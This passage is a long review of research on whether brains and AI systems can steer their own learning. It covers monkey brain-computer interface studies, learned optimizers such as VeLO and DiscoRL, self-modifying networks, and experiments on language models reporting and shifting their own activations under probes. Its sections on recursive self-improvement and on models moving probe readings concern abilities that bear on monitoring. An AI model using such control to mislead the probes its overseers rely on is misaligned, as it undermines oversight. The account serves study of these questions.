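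In all these experiments, the experimenters chose the neuron and the direction of change, and equipment supplied a reading that the animal could not otherwise get. The animal only had to find something that produced food. It also controlled a neuron's firing, which is different from controlling a synapse. Anyone who decides to move a hand changes the firing of neurons in the motor cortex, whether or not any synapse changes. Researchers have since adapted this feedback design to language models.

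### Patterns that monkeys could and could not learn

The firing rates of neurons in a network do not vary independently. Suppose two neurons always fire at the same rate, and both go from 5 spikes a second to 8. An animal can easily control a cursor whose speed depends on the sum of the two rates, because the sum goes from 10 to 16. If the speed depends on the difference instead, the cursor stays still, because the difference remains 0. To move it, the animal would have to make the two neurons fire at different rates.

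In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) tested whether monkeys could do this. Two monkeys moved a cursor to one of eight targets through a brain-computer interface, a device that turns recorded brain activity into commands. The interface used signals from 85 to 91 electrodes in the motor cortex. Each morning the researchers worked out which electrodes' signals tended to vary together, and summarised these patterns with ten numbers. They use the term "intrinsic manifold" for the set of activity patterns that ten such numbers can describe. The interface computed the ten numbers from the neural signals and used them to set the cursor's speed and direction.

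This arrangement let the researchers disrupt the monkeys' control in two ways. When they shuffled the ten numbers, the monkey's usual patterns of activity moved the cursor in new directions, so the monkey could succeed by using familiar patterns for different purposes. When they shuffled the electrode signals before the interface computed the ten numbers, the monkey had to produce new combinations of activity. In a press release, the NIH, the US medical research agency, compared the task to using an upside-down computer mouse.

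The monkeys practised each new mapping for 400 or 600 trials. Sadtler and colleagues scored learning from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (a return to the original performance). Both monkeys learned significantly better in the 42 sessions where familiar patterns were enough than in the 54 sessions that required new ones, where performance mostly stayed poor. When the original mapping came back, the monkeys briefly did worse after sessions where familiar patterns were enough, a sign that they had learned something, but not after sessions that required new ones.

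The researchers also checked that the two kinds of shuffle were equally disruptive at first and required similar changes in individual neurons. For one monkey, they also used the same number of possible shuffles for each kind, 3,628,800. These checks make it unlikely that the new patterns were hard to learn just because the task was harder in some other way.

Sadtler and colleagues also found that the monkeys did not get better at learning new mappings over the course of the study, even though they learned many of them.

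The limit they found applies to a few hours of practice. In later experiments, monkeys learned mappings that required new patterns, but only over several days and with gradually harder training. Another limit concerns the order of the patterns. Pecchia's *The One-Way Paths of Neural Population Activity* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers challenged animals to run a natural sequence of activity in reverse. The animals could not do it within one to two hours, even with visual feedback and a reward.

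These limits may reflect what an animal can intend more than what its synapses can do. One explanation for the quick successes is that the monkey learns to aim somewhere else. If the cursor goes left when the monkey intends to move it up, the monkey can intend a different movement, and its motor cortex then produces a familiar pattern without any new wiring there.

Longer practice helps people too. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* (2026) reports that a paralysed man who typed through a brain implant went from 30–40 characters a minute to 110. The program that translated his brain activity into letters kept the same design, and its accuracy was stable, so much of the gain probably came from his own learning. He chose to practise, and the practice changed how his brain produced the movements he imagined.

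### Opening the gate from outside

Neuromodulators are a more direct way to induce plasticity. The nucleus basalis, a structure deep in the forebrain, controls the release of acetylcholine in the cortex. Kilgard and Merzenich stimulated it electrically in adult rats while playing sounds (*Cortical map reorganization enabled by nucleus basalis activity*, 1998). The auditory cortex reorganised on a large scale. Depending on the sound, the range of frequencies that neurons responded to narrowed, widened or stayed the same. For example, pairing the stimulation with low sounds increased the number of neurons that responded to them, as *Advice for translational neuroscience* (2025) recounts.

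A companion study, *Plasticity of temporal information processing in the primary auditory cortex* (1998), paired the stimulation with trains of tones 300 to 400 times a day for 20 to 25 days. Neurons in this area normally cannot follow more than about 12 tones a second. Pairing with 15 tones a second raised the limit, while pairing with 5 a second weakened the response to fast sounds. Stimulation made the cortex more changeable, but whether the change was useful depended on the sounds paired with it.

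The same principle applies to movement. In *Local activation of α2 adrenergic receptors is required for vagus nerve stimulation* (2021), researchers stimulated rats' vagus nerve, which influences several neuromodulators, when the rats pressed a lever correctly. The area of motor cortex that controls the part of the forelimb used for the task grew, and no other area changed significantly.

A larger cortical area does not always improve performance, though. *Cortical encoding of pitch* reports that directly stimulating the cortex of rats enlarged the area that responds to certain frequencies, but the rats became no better at telling frequencies apart. Someone who could rewrite their own cortical maps would still have to test whether the changes improved their performance.

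### What attention changes

People can direct their attention, although they cannot stimulate their own nucleus basalis at will. Daniel Polley and colleagues reported in 2006 that rats trained on identical sounds developed different changes in the auditory cortex depending on whether they had to attend to pitch or to loudness. *Neural circuits underlying adaptation and learning in the perception of auditory space* describes how ferrets' auditory neurons quickly changed what they responded to when the animals had to pick out a target sound, but not when they heard the same sounds passively.

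In other experiments, attention mattered less. In *Tuning instability of non-columnar neurons in the salt-and-pepper whisker map* (2022), six mice had to attend to touches on their whiskers, while five others received the same touches but had to attend to sounds. The two groups' whisker maps were broadly similar. Attention is also not always necessary for a map to change. In *Auditory map reorganization and pitch discrimination in adult rats*, thirty days of quiet background noise changed the rats' auditory maps, although they had no task involving the noise.

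Attention can influence which changes occur in the cortex, but the cortex also changes without it. A person who decides to listen to the bass line of a song probably affects what their auditory cortex learns from the song, but the learning rule determines how the cortex changes in response.

### Choosing how to study

People also choose how to practise, and they can be wrong about what works. In a 2006 study by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students read short passages and then either reread them or wrote down what they could remember. The students who reread recalled more after five minutes, but those who had tested themselves recalled more after two days and after a week. In a second experiment, the students who had only reread were the most confident about how much they would remember.

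If those students had been able to observe how well they were memorizing the text, they would presumably not have preferred rereading. Introspection did not show them that it was the worse method, but a test a week later did. Anyone who learns about this result can test themselves instead of rereading, in every later subject. They would then be deliberately changing how they learn, without needing access to their synapses.

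In terms of the network with one weight, people often choose their training examples and can choose how they practise. They may influence something like the step size through attention, sleep or drugs, but they cannot read or set a weight directly.

### The case for conscious control

*AI self-improvement is possible*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, lists five ways one system could manage a neural network and argues that people consciously use at least some of them.

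| Method | Proposed human example | What supports the example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting hyperparameters, such as the learning rate | Dismissing a loss as a rare piece of bad luck | Everyday experience, and an inference from the effects of LSD |
| Changing the connections between subsystems | Switching to the skills of a familiar game when starting a new one | Everyday experience; the mechanism is a conjecture |
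| Changing the gradients or targets of learning | Adjusting play in the new game towards another practised activity | Everyday experience; the mechanism is a conjecture |
| Changing weights directly | Copying the neural system for the familiar game; picturing an object from a description | Introspection, and an argument from speed |
| Adding tools | Using notes or a calculator | Direct observation |

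Control of the learning rate is the most important case, because it would mean that people control how much they learn from an experience. The post says people can tell themselves that an event was a rare accident, or that it is more common than most people think. It adds that LSD makes people update faster, so the brain must have controls for the learning rate and presumably uses them.

Work on neuromodulators shows that the brain does have such controls. But a drug's effect on a setting does not show that a person can change the setting at will. Insulin injections lower blood sugar, for example, but nobody can lower their blood sugar by deciding to. A gambler who dismisses a loss as bad luck might also remember it as vividly as anyone and just draw a different conclusion from it, without changing any such setting. To test whether this kind of belief affects learning, researchers could give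 two groups the same series of wins and losses, tell only one group that the losses were flukes, and compare how quickly their later choices changed. A difference would show that a belief can alter learning, but not whether it did so by changing the plasticity of any synapse.

A beginner who is told to play a new game like one they already know, but with something added, can improve quickly. According to the post, the brain copies the weights for the old game and then trains the copy on the new one. No measurement supports this, and quick improvement doesn't require it, since a language model can use an instruction to do better at a new task while its weights stay fixed.

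For the claim about changing weights directly, the post relies on how its author seems to visualise objects, which the author admits is less convincing to other people. The post therefore also argues that people picture an object from a description too quickly for the brain to have trained a network on that object, so one network must produce the settings for another. The speed is a fair objection to the idea that the brain trains a network on each object, but it supports the proposed alternative only if the brain represents objects the way certain computer graphics models do, which is the point in question.

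A separate argument starts from the fact that human children take longer than other animals to learn basic actions such as walking, yet end up far more capable. The post rules out deeper networks as the reason, because humans react about as fast as other animals of similar size. It also rules out slower but better learning architectures, because the brightest adults were generally quick learners as children. It concludes that people use self-improvement for things that most animals learn by simple trial and error. This conclusion holds only if there are no other explanations, and a comment below the post suggests one, that a baby with a more developed brain would have a head too large for a safe birth.

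The post also describes a limit on conscious control. Someone who is trying to lose weight may still eat a cake put in front of them, because hunger overrides the decision. If so, people don't fully control the criterion their brain uses to judge outcomes. They can influence it indirectly, for example by having a child, knowing this will probably change what they care about.

The evidence so far supports the post's claim that people manage their own learning, and its examples of tools and instructions are hard to dispute. Its claims about mechanisms, including mechanisms that would give people access to their own weights, are hypotheses.

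### Brains and software

Software is far easier to inspect than a brain. Sadtler and colleagues recorded from fewer than 100 electrodes, a tiny sample of the motor cortex, and they measured firing, not the strength of synapses. An engineer can read every weight in a neural network exactly, but may still not understand them. The network itself usually can't read its own weights.

Researchers can easily copy software but cannot copy a brain. This difference matters most for testing, because a fair comparison of learning procedures must start with identical learners. Roediger and Karpicke had to compare groups of different students, because a student can read a passage for the first time only once. Sadtler and colleagues had to recalibrate their interface every day, and one monkey's neural activity varied too much between days for them to reuse the previous day's calibration.

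An engineer can also undo a bad update by loading an older file. A brain can undo a change only through more learning, which may not restore its earlier state. In a later version of the cursor experiment, after monkeys learned a new mapping, they used different brain activity for a familiar one than they had before. This can be an advantage because the brain may keep some of what it learned, while loading an older file discards the whole update.

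Because of these differences, human limits are a poor guide to what AI systems cannot do. People cannot edit their synapses, partly because they have no way to reach them. A program that is allowed to edit its weight file does not have this problem, although it still needs a method for choosing what to change.

Human and animal abilities are a poor guide to what AI systems can do. A monkey that learns to control a neuron has dopamine, metaplasticity and a learning rule that keeps working throughout its life. A deployed language model with fixed weights has none of these unless developers add something similar. *AI self-improvement is possible* rejects the argument that, because no person has become ultra-intelligent through self-improvement, self-improvement must level off. It estimates that a fully parallel AI system could go through the equivalent of human development in five minutes to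 a day. Signals travel about a million times as fast in wires as in most neurons, and twenty years divided by a million is about ten minutes. But children also spend those years waiting for things to fall, for people to answer and for their own mistakes to have consequences, and faster circuits do not speed up any of that.

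## Experiments with learning rules that are themselves learned

Brains adjust how readily their synapses change without representing the rule they are adjusting. Similarly, an automatic process in software can improve a learning procedure even if no part of the system reasons about learning. A little extra arithmetic is enough to demonstrate this.

### A step size that adjusts itself

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its error is w²/2, so the slope of the error is w. Training starts from w = 10 with a step size of 0.1. The first update brings w to 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 9. If the step size stays the same, the second update brings it to 8.1.

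A second rule can change the step size after each update by adding 0.001 times the product of the last two slopes. Here the slopes are 10 and 9, so the step size rises by 0.09, from 0.1 to 0.19. The second update then brings w to 9 − 0.19 × 9 = 7.29, which the fixed step size reaches only on the third update.

The product of the two slopes indicates whether the last step was too short. If the slopes have the same sign, w has not yet passed the minimum, and a slightly longer step would have lowered the error further. If w has overshot, the slopes have opposite signs and the step size shrinks. This is gradient descent on the step size itself, because the slope of the new error with respect to the step size is minus the product of the two slopes.

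The network now learns faster, but a person still has to choose the 0.001. If they had chosen 0.1 instead, the step size would have jumped to 9.1 and w to −72.9. Another rule could adjust the 0.001, but that rule would need a setting of its own.

### Learned optimizers

In this example, an inner loop changes the weight and an outer loop changes how the inner loop does so. In the same arrangement, a small neural network can replace the whole update formula, and the outer loop trains that network. The network is called a learned optimizer, because an optimizer is the procedure that turns slopes into weight changes.

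*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) described the most ambitious attempt of its time to learn a learning rule. VeLO has a tiny network for each weight in the model it trains, which takes recent slopes as input and outputs the change to make to that weight. A larger network sets up these tiny networks separately for each layer, using information such as the current error and how much training is complete.

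The outer loop improved VeLO by making small random changes to VeLO's weights, training models to completion with each version, and shifting the weights in the direction that gave a lower final error. A program generated the models at random, from image classifiers to language models. The process took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with Adam, a widely used hand-designed optimizer, on 83 fairly small tasks similar to those in VeLO's training. They tuned Adam's step size for each task. VeLO was faster on all 83 and more than four times as fast on about half. It had also learned, without being programmed to, to raise its step size at the start of training and lower it towards the end.

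VeLO's gains carried over to some unfamiliar kinds of model, but it fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs of more than about 200,000 updates. It also did poorly at teaching a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk; with one training method, the ant learned only to stand still.

An independent test was less favourable to VeLO. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared it on four large tasks with five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings. VeLO reached the lowest training error on only one task, which used graph data, and it was not generally faster. In a related test of six tasks, Metz and colleagues had found VeLO behind Adam only on that same task. Metz and colleagues had tuned Adam's settings, while Rezk and colleagues had not, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

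Rezk and colleagues also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. Users have to specify in advance how many updates it will make. On one task, VeLO reached the target training error in time only when this setting was 25% below the full number of updates, and on another only when it was the full number.

Later learned optimizers work better on new tasks and take far less compute to train. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained an optimizer for 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks that involved classifying 8 × 8 pixel images. The optimizer then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than anything in its own training, and was competitive with a well-tuned version of Adam. It also matched that baseline on Atari games. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes an optimizer that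 was trained on runs of 160 updates and then worked on unfamiliar language tasks for 100,000 updates.

Celo2 generalizes better partly because less of it is learned. Users choose the step size, and Moudgil and colleagues tried seven values for each task. Hand-designed operations also reshape and rescale the learned update before it changes the weights. An earlier version that learned its own step-size schedule failed on large tasks.

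### Using a learned optimizer to train another

A learned optimizer is a neural network, so it could in principle train its successor. Metz and colleagues tried this with VeLO. In most of their small tests, VeLO trained simpler learned optimizers at least as well as Adam did, though training was often unstable.

Metz and colleagues then used VeLO to train a new optimizer of the same design on about 4,000 machines. The error fell at first, but training became unstable after about 500 updates. VeLO did successfully train an optimizer of an older design, which kept improving over three days. They concluded that self-improving optimizers were not yet achievable.

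Even a successful run would have shown recursive self-improvement only if the successor also outperformed one trained by an ordinary optimizer with the same amount of computation.

### Reinforcement-learning rules discovered by machine

A learned optimizer determines how to change the weights, but people still write the formula for the error. This formula is harder to write in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its actions, because a reward may depend on something the agent did much earlier. One hand-designed method, DQN, trains a network to estimate the future reward that follows each action. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues asked whether a machine could discover alternatives even to basic concepts such as estimating future reward.

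Google DeepMind's later method, DiscoRL, replaces the formula with a network called the meta-network. An agent outputs the probabilities of its possible actions, along with extra predictions that have no predefined meaning. The meta-network takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and produces targets, and gradient descent moves the agent's outputs towards them.

At first the meta-network is random, so its targets are useless. The outer loop trains many agents in different games, calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected their rewards, and adjusts the meta-network to increase those rewards.

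*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for their *Nature* paper, describes two rules found in this way. Disco57 was learned from 57 Atari games and also worked in two collections of games not used in its training. Adding those collections to the training produced Disco103, which the team tested on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that more varied training games produced stronger rules. Some of the extra predictions came to anticipate large rewards, although the team had not specified this.

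Outside tests of Disco103 have had mixed results. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used it to train small agents on six tasks. The agents scored about twice as high as DQN on the Atari game Qbert and slightly higher on Seaquest, but lower on the other four tasks. They read the game's memory instead of the screen and trained for a much shorter time, so this was not a replication of the original Atari results.

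Gaspard also reran the discovery procedure at a small scale, starting from a random meta-network. This run used about 616 GPU-hours, whereas Disco103 had required 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours. Random neural networks determined both what happened in the training games and the rewards. The resulting rule trained agents better than the initial random rule on all 26 games tested, including six human-designed games that were not used to discover it. DQN did better than the discovered rule on all six. This is independent evidence that an outer loop can turn a useless rule into a useful one, though it comes from a single run.

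A learned rule can appear to have an advantage that comes from another difference between the methods being compared. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Haomin Luo (2026) reversed the effects of an agent's actions partway through a simple ball-catching game. DQN did slightly better than the learned rule Disco103 when both stored the same amount of past experience. Disco103 had seemed to recover much better than DQN when the amounts were different.

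*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) found a similar problem when two agents learned together. In a short navigation task, a team with a Disco103 agent improved its score by 1.07, but when the trained agent worked with the untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before training. The team's gain therefore did not show that the agent itself had improved. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a standard hand-designed method, both with its own partner and with unfamiliar ones.

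It is also unclear whether DiscoRL's approach is the best way to find such rules. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) noted a "severe lack of comparison" between the alternatives.

### Networks that change their own weights

VeLO and Disco103 are separate from the networks they train. In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber proposed removing this separation, so that a network's weights would determine their own changes. Irie, Schlag and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, developed a practical version in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022).

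A weight matrix is a table of weights that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. In this design, the output contains an answer, along with a key, a query and a step size that determine how the matrix changes next. The matrix changes so that its response to the key moves towards its response to the query. For example, if it responds to the key with 2 and to the query with 6, a step size of 0.5 changes its response to the key to 4. The changed matrix processes the next input, so it may produce a different key, query and step size than the old matrix would have.

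Irie and colleagues report competitive performance in learning from a few examples and in learning several computer-generated games. But people wrote the formula that turns a key, a query and a step size into a change in the matrix's weights, and the matrix cannot alter that formula. According to *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), ordinary training determines only the initial matrix of such a layer, which encodes the first version of the self-modification algorithm.

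Researchers at Google used a related component in an architecture called Hope. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, a part called attention combines information from the words in the input and adapts with each new word. Other parts store long-term knowledge in weights that do not change after training. Hope adds parts that change at intermediate speeds. The faster ones adapt sooner, but the slower ones keep information for longer.

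Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope on tasks such as learning a new language, answering questions about new documents and finding facts in long texts, and report promising results. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts only the self-modifying component and applies it to images instead of language, so it does not replicate those results. It also reports that the component's updates were unstable when nothing limited them. A scheme for controlling the step size solved this, so the network could change itself reliably only within limits that people had added.

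### A learning algorithm inside fixed weights

In-context learning changes no weights at all. In one simple case, researchers have worked out exactly how a network could do it.

Suppose the input contains two examples, 1 with answer 5 and 2 with answer 10, and then asks for the answer to 3. One way to find it is to multiply the input by a weight w, trained by gradient descent starting from 0. If the error is half the squared difference, averaged over the examples, its slope at w = 0 is −(1 × 5 + 2 × 10)/2 = −12.5. One update with a step size of 0.4 brings w to 5, and the prediction for 3 is 15.

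A network can reach the same prediction without ever storing w = 5. It multiplies each example's answer by the product of that example's input and the new input, then adds up the results:

5 × (1 × 3) + 10 × (2 × 3) = 75

Multiplying by 0.2, the step size divided by the number of examples, gives 15 again. Attention computes sums of this kind. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved that one layer of a simplified form of attention can exactly reproduce a step of gradient descent.

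They also tested whether training finds this solution. They trained a single layer only to make correct predictions, using a stream of randomly generated problems, mostly with ten examples each. The trained layer performed the same as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the hand-built solution apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect the output. Training had also found a good step size. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent.

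So ordinary training can create a learning algorithm that nobody specified inside a network. But these networks were small and trained only on this type of problem. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) found that even somewhat deeper networks used a hybrid algorithm that was hard to match to the theory.

### Whether language models do this

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) claimed that GPT models perform a hidden form of gradient descent. The paper showed that attention and gradient descent have a similar mathematical form, and found that giving a model examples in its input affected it much as training on those examples did.

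Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, disagreed. They pointed out that the existence of weights that can carry out gradient descent does not show that a language model acquires such weights by learning to predict text. In the hand-built solution, some weight matrices would consist almost entirely of zeros at the size of LLaMa-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. The real model's matrices have far fewer weights near zero.

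Shen and colleagues also pointed out that a language model's answers can change when someone rearranges the examples in its input, while gradient descent on the average error gives the same result in any order. This argument does not rule out gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time, because its result also depends on their order. However, in LLaMa-7B, they found that gradient descent and examples in the input changed the model's outputs differently. They concluded that the equivalence of the two was still an open hypothesis.

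Alternatively, the examples may mainly help the model identify a task it already learned in training, rather than teach it a new one, as *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) suggests. The paper cites an experiment in which replacing the examples' answers with random ones barely affected performance. If the model had been learning from those answers, it should have done much worse.

That cannot be the whole explanation, though. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) reports that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 can predict the outputs of mathematical functions from numerical examples. Examples with random answers would be useless for this task. The paper also cites evidence that larger models can follow examples that contradict their expectations. Language models therefore seem able to learn something new from their input, but this does not show that they do it by gradient descent.

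### Why the system does not yet control its learning rule

All these systems use learning rules that people did not write in full, but each one leaves something fixed while it learns.

| Design | What changes during learning | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-adjusting step size | The weight and the step size | The 0.001 and the rule that uses it |
| VeLO | The weights of the model it trains | VeLO's own weights |
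| Disco103 | The agent's weights and the rule's memory of earlier updates | The rule's own weights |
| Self-referential weight matrix | The whole matrix | The formula for changing it |
| Hope | Several parts of the model, at different speeds | The form of their updates |
| In-context learning | The network's activity | All the weights |

People also chose the evaluation criterion in each case. VeLO's outer loop scored optimizers only on the error at the end of training, and the resulting optimizer sometimes lets the error rise partway through. This is a sensible way to meet the criterion, but VeLO cannot assess whether the criterion is a good one.

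Some of these rules use information about how learning is going. For example, Luo found that Disco103's memory of earlier updates helped it handle rewards of very different sizes. It learned the ball-catching game well when reward sizes ranged over six powers of ten, compared with three when Luo kept resetting the memory to zero. But these experiments have not shown what Koch calls reflexive change, because a system can keep track of its learning without representing the rule that governs it.

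Metz and colleagues found that VeLO was unreliable on long runs, so they released a version with what they called "guard rails". If a user asks for more than 150,000 updates, the program combines the slopes from several steps into one update to keep the number of updates below that limit. People had to notice the failure, identify when it happened and change the procedure to avoid it, because VeLO can only turn slopes and statistics into weight changes.

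## Experiments on whether models can observe and steer their own internal states

Learned optimizers change networks without representing how those networks learn, but a large language model can explain gradient descent and suggest how to fix a badly chosen step size. Being able to explain how networks learn doesn't mean a model can correctly report its own current state, and neither ability means it can change that state on purpose. Similarly, a person can know how the heart works without being able to tell their own heart rate or slow it down.

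A language model's current state consists of its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In the network with one weight, if w = 2 and the input is 3, the activation is 6. A different input would change the activation but not the weight.

### Why fluent self-description is weak evidence

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) points out that language models can sound introspective simply because they learn from people's descriptions of their own thoughts. Even a model's true statements about itself may not come from introspection. For example, a model can correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because training taught it to.

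*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its arithmetic. When it calculated 5 × √0.64, rounded down, the steps it reported matched its internal computations. When it added 36 and 59, it used several internal mechanisms, including one that estimated the sum at about 92, but described steps it had not used. The wording of such explanations does not show which one is correct.

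A model can also answer a question about itself correctly by reading its own output. One experiment found that a model could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its next word. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in which a model generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the setting was. A different model that saw the same text could judge the temperature just as well.

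To show that a model has introspective access, researchers have to do more than check whether its report about its internal state is true. They can alter the state and see whether the report changes with it, or they can compare the model with an outside observer that sees the same text.

### Labels taken from a model's own activations

Li and colleagues adapted the experiments in which an animal sees a reading of its own neural activity. They gave several models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families first-person descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations over the words and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction.

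For example, suppose a model has only two activations and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A sentence with activations (3, 1) scores 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and one with activations (1, 1) scores 1.4. With a cut-off of 2, the first sentence gets label 1 and the second gets label 0. The model is given many labelled sentences, up to 256 in some tests, but no explanation of what the labels measure.

The model then had to give the label for a new sentence, write a sentence that matched a given label, or shift its activations towards a label while processing a sentence the researchers supplied.

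One direction separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them from sentence to sentence. Models reported and controlled their activations best along the moral direction, and did better along directions with high variation than along those with low variation. Even when reporting, they fell well short of what an ideal observer could have worked out from the activations. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control only a small part of their activation space, and compare this with Sadtler and colleagues' finding that monkeys quickly learned only tasks that used familiar patterns of neural activity.

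The control was also imprecise, since an instruction aimed at one direction moved the activations along others too. For the directions with the most variation, instructions aimed at some other direction usually had a larger effect than instructions aimed at the direction itself.

Control was much weaker when the researchers supplied the sentence than when the model wrote its own. This suggests that much of the effect came from the model's choice of words.

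### How much the text gives away

Aoki and colleagues argue that the models could have succeeded without any access to their activations. If sentences about helping people carry label 1 and sentences about harming them carry label 0, a model can simply write another sentence about helping, which will produce the right activations. Supplying the model with a sentence does not fully solve this problem, because the model may still be preparing a moral sentence of its own, and its activations may reflect that plan.

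In a stricter test, the model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 rounds while trying to raise a score between 0 and 100. The score came from a probe, a small classifier trained to read the model's activations. The model did not know what the probe measured, which could be, for example, how positive the sentence was. Some sessions reversed the score, and others replaced it with random numbers.

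In the sentiment test, the probe's reading drifted upwards under all three kinds of score, so a rise alone was not evidence of control. Aoki and colleagues compared the score with its reverse and found a significant difference in the expected direction in 45 of 120 tests across four models, always with a small effect. Half of the 120 tests measured what the model said about the sentence rather than the model's activations. The 45 significant results are more than chance would produce, but 24 of them came from the sentiment data, where a run of high scores could make the conversation more positive without any attempt at control.

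*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) dealt with both problems by adding an outside writer and by telling models to lower the score in some sessions and raise it in others. It used 42 measurements of activations, most chosen to have no obvious connection to the meaning of the text. On its scale, 100 points cover almost the whole range that ordinary sentences produce.

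When five models wrote their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by 24 points in the required direction and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while the other three barely moved theirs. But when a different model wrote the sentences and saw the resulting scores, it did as well as its general skill at the task predicted. Models were not measurably better at choosing words when the activations were their own.

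Baldelli and colleagues then kept the sentence fixed for ten models with between 9 and 32 billion weights. After 30 rounds, the instructions to raise and lower the score produced readings 1.8 points apart in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. In the other seven models, the gap stayed within 0.2 points of zero. Explaining how the score worked made no difference to the two Qwen models. So a few models have a tiny amount of control over their activations that does not depend on choosing words, and larger models may have more.

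Researchers can test a model's reports about its internal states by changing its activations directly while keeping the text the same. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) applied this test to models that reported which of their internal beliefs was dominant. The reports shifted with the activations, which the paper treats as preliminary evidence that the models monitor their internal states.

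Such a shift is not conclusive. Lindsey notes that if researchers push a model's activations towards "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" only because the word has become more likely. In that case, the model would not have registered anything about its own state before answering.

### Concepts inserted into activations

Lindsey tried to avoid this problem by asking models whether anything had been inserted. He works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and announced the results in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

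Lindsey first recorded a model's activations when it received the request "Tell me about" followed by a particular word, then subtracted its average activations for other words. He used the difference as a pattern for that concept. He added the pattern to the model's activations at one layer, which is one stage of the network's processing, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

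Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. The model often missed weaker injections, and stronger ones could make it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. The older Opus 4 did about as well, but among the other Claude models, more capable ones were not consistently better.

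False alarms matter as much as detections, since a model that always answered "yes" would detect every injection. Across 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported one. Some unreleased versions, trained to refuse fewer requests, gave many false alarms. Models trained only to predict text also gave many, and none of them detected injections more often than their false alarms would explain. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

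However, the model's success depended partly on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the injected concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally answered that the word was an accident. If he had inserted the pattern for "bread" into its activations before that point, it more often said the word was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason. Inserting the pattern afterwards had no such effect. This is evidence that the model has some access to its earlier activations, but it also shows that altering those activations can lead the model to give a false report. Inserting the pattern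 worked best slightly more than halfway through the network, so this experiment probably involved a different mechanism.

Two later papers found similar detection in other models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) replicated the injection experiment in large open models. The models could detect that something was abnormal even when they could not reliably identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete words. This fits Lindsey's finding that random patterns, which stood for no concept, led Opus 4.1 to report an injection in 9 of 100 trials when they were strong enough. The concepts it named in those trials had no discernible pattern.

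In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers told models that half of the trials would contain an injection. The paper reports moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and traces the ability to post-training. Suppressing the activation patterns associated with refusals improved detection by about 50%, and adding a specially trained pattern improved it by about 75%. Ordinary questioning may therefore underestimate what models can detect.

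An alarm that goes off when activations look abnormal could be useful to a system that monitors itself, but it gives the system little information about what is wrong or how to fix it. It also falls far short of Zhang and colleagues' threshold for introspection, and they describe current models as showing only "quasi-introspection".

### Steering one answer and steering an update

Lindsey also asked models to copy a sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as aquariums. The activations on the copied sentence moved towards the pattern for aquariums. They moved less when the model was told not to think about aquariums, though often still more than for words that the prompt did not mention. Offering a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction, while a passing remark about them had little or no effect. All the Claude models tested responded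 in this way.

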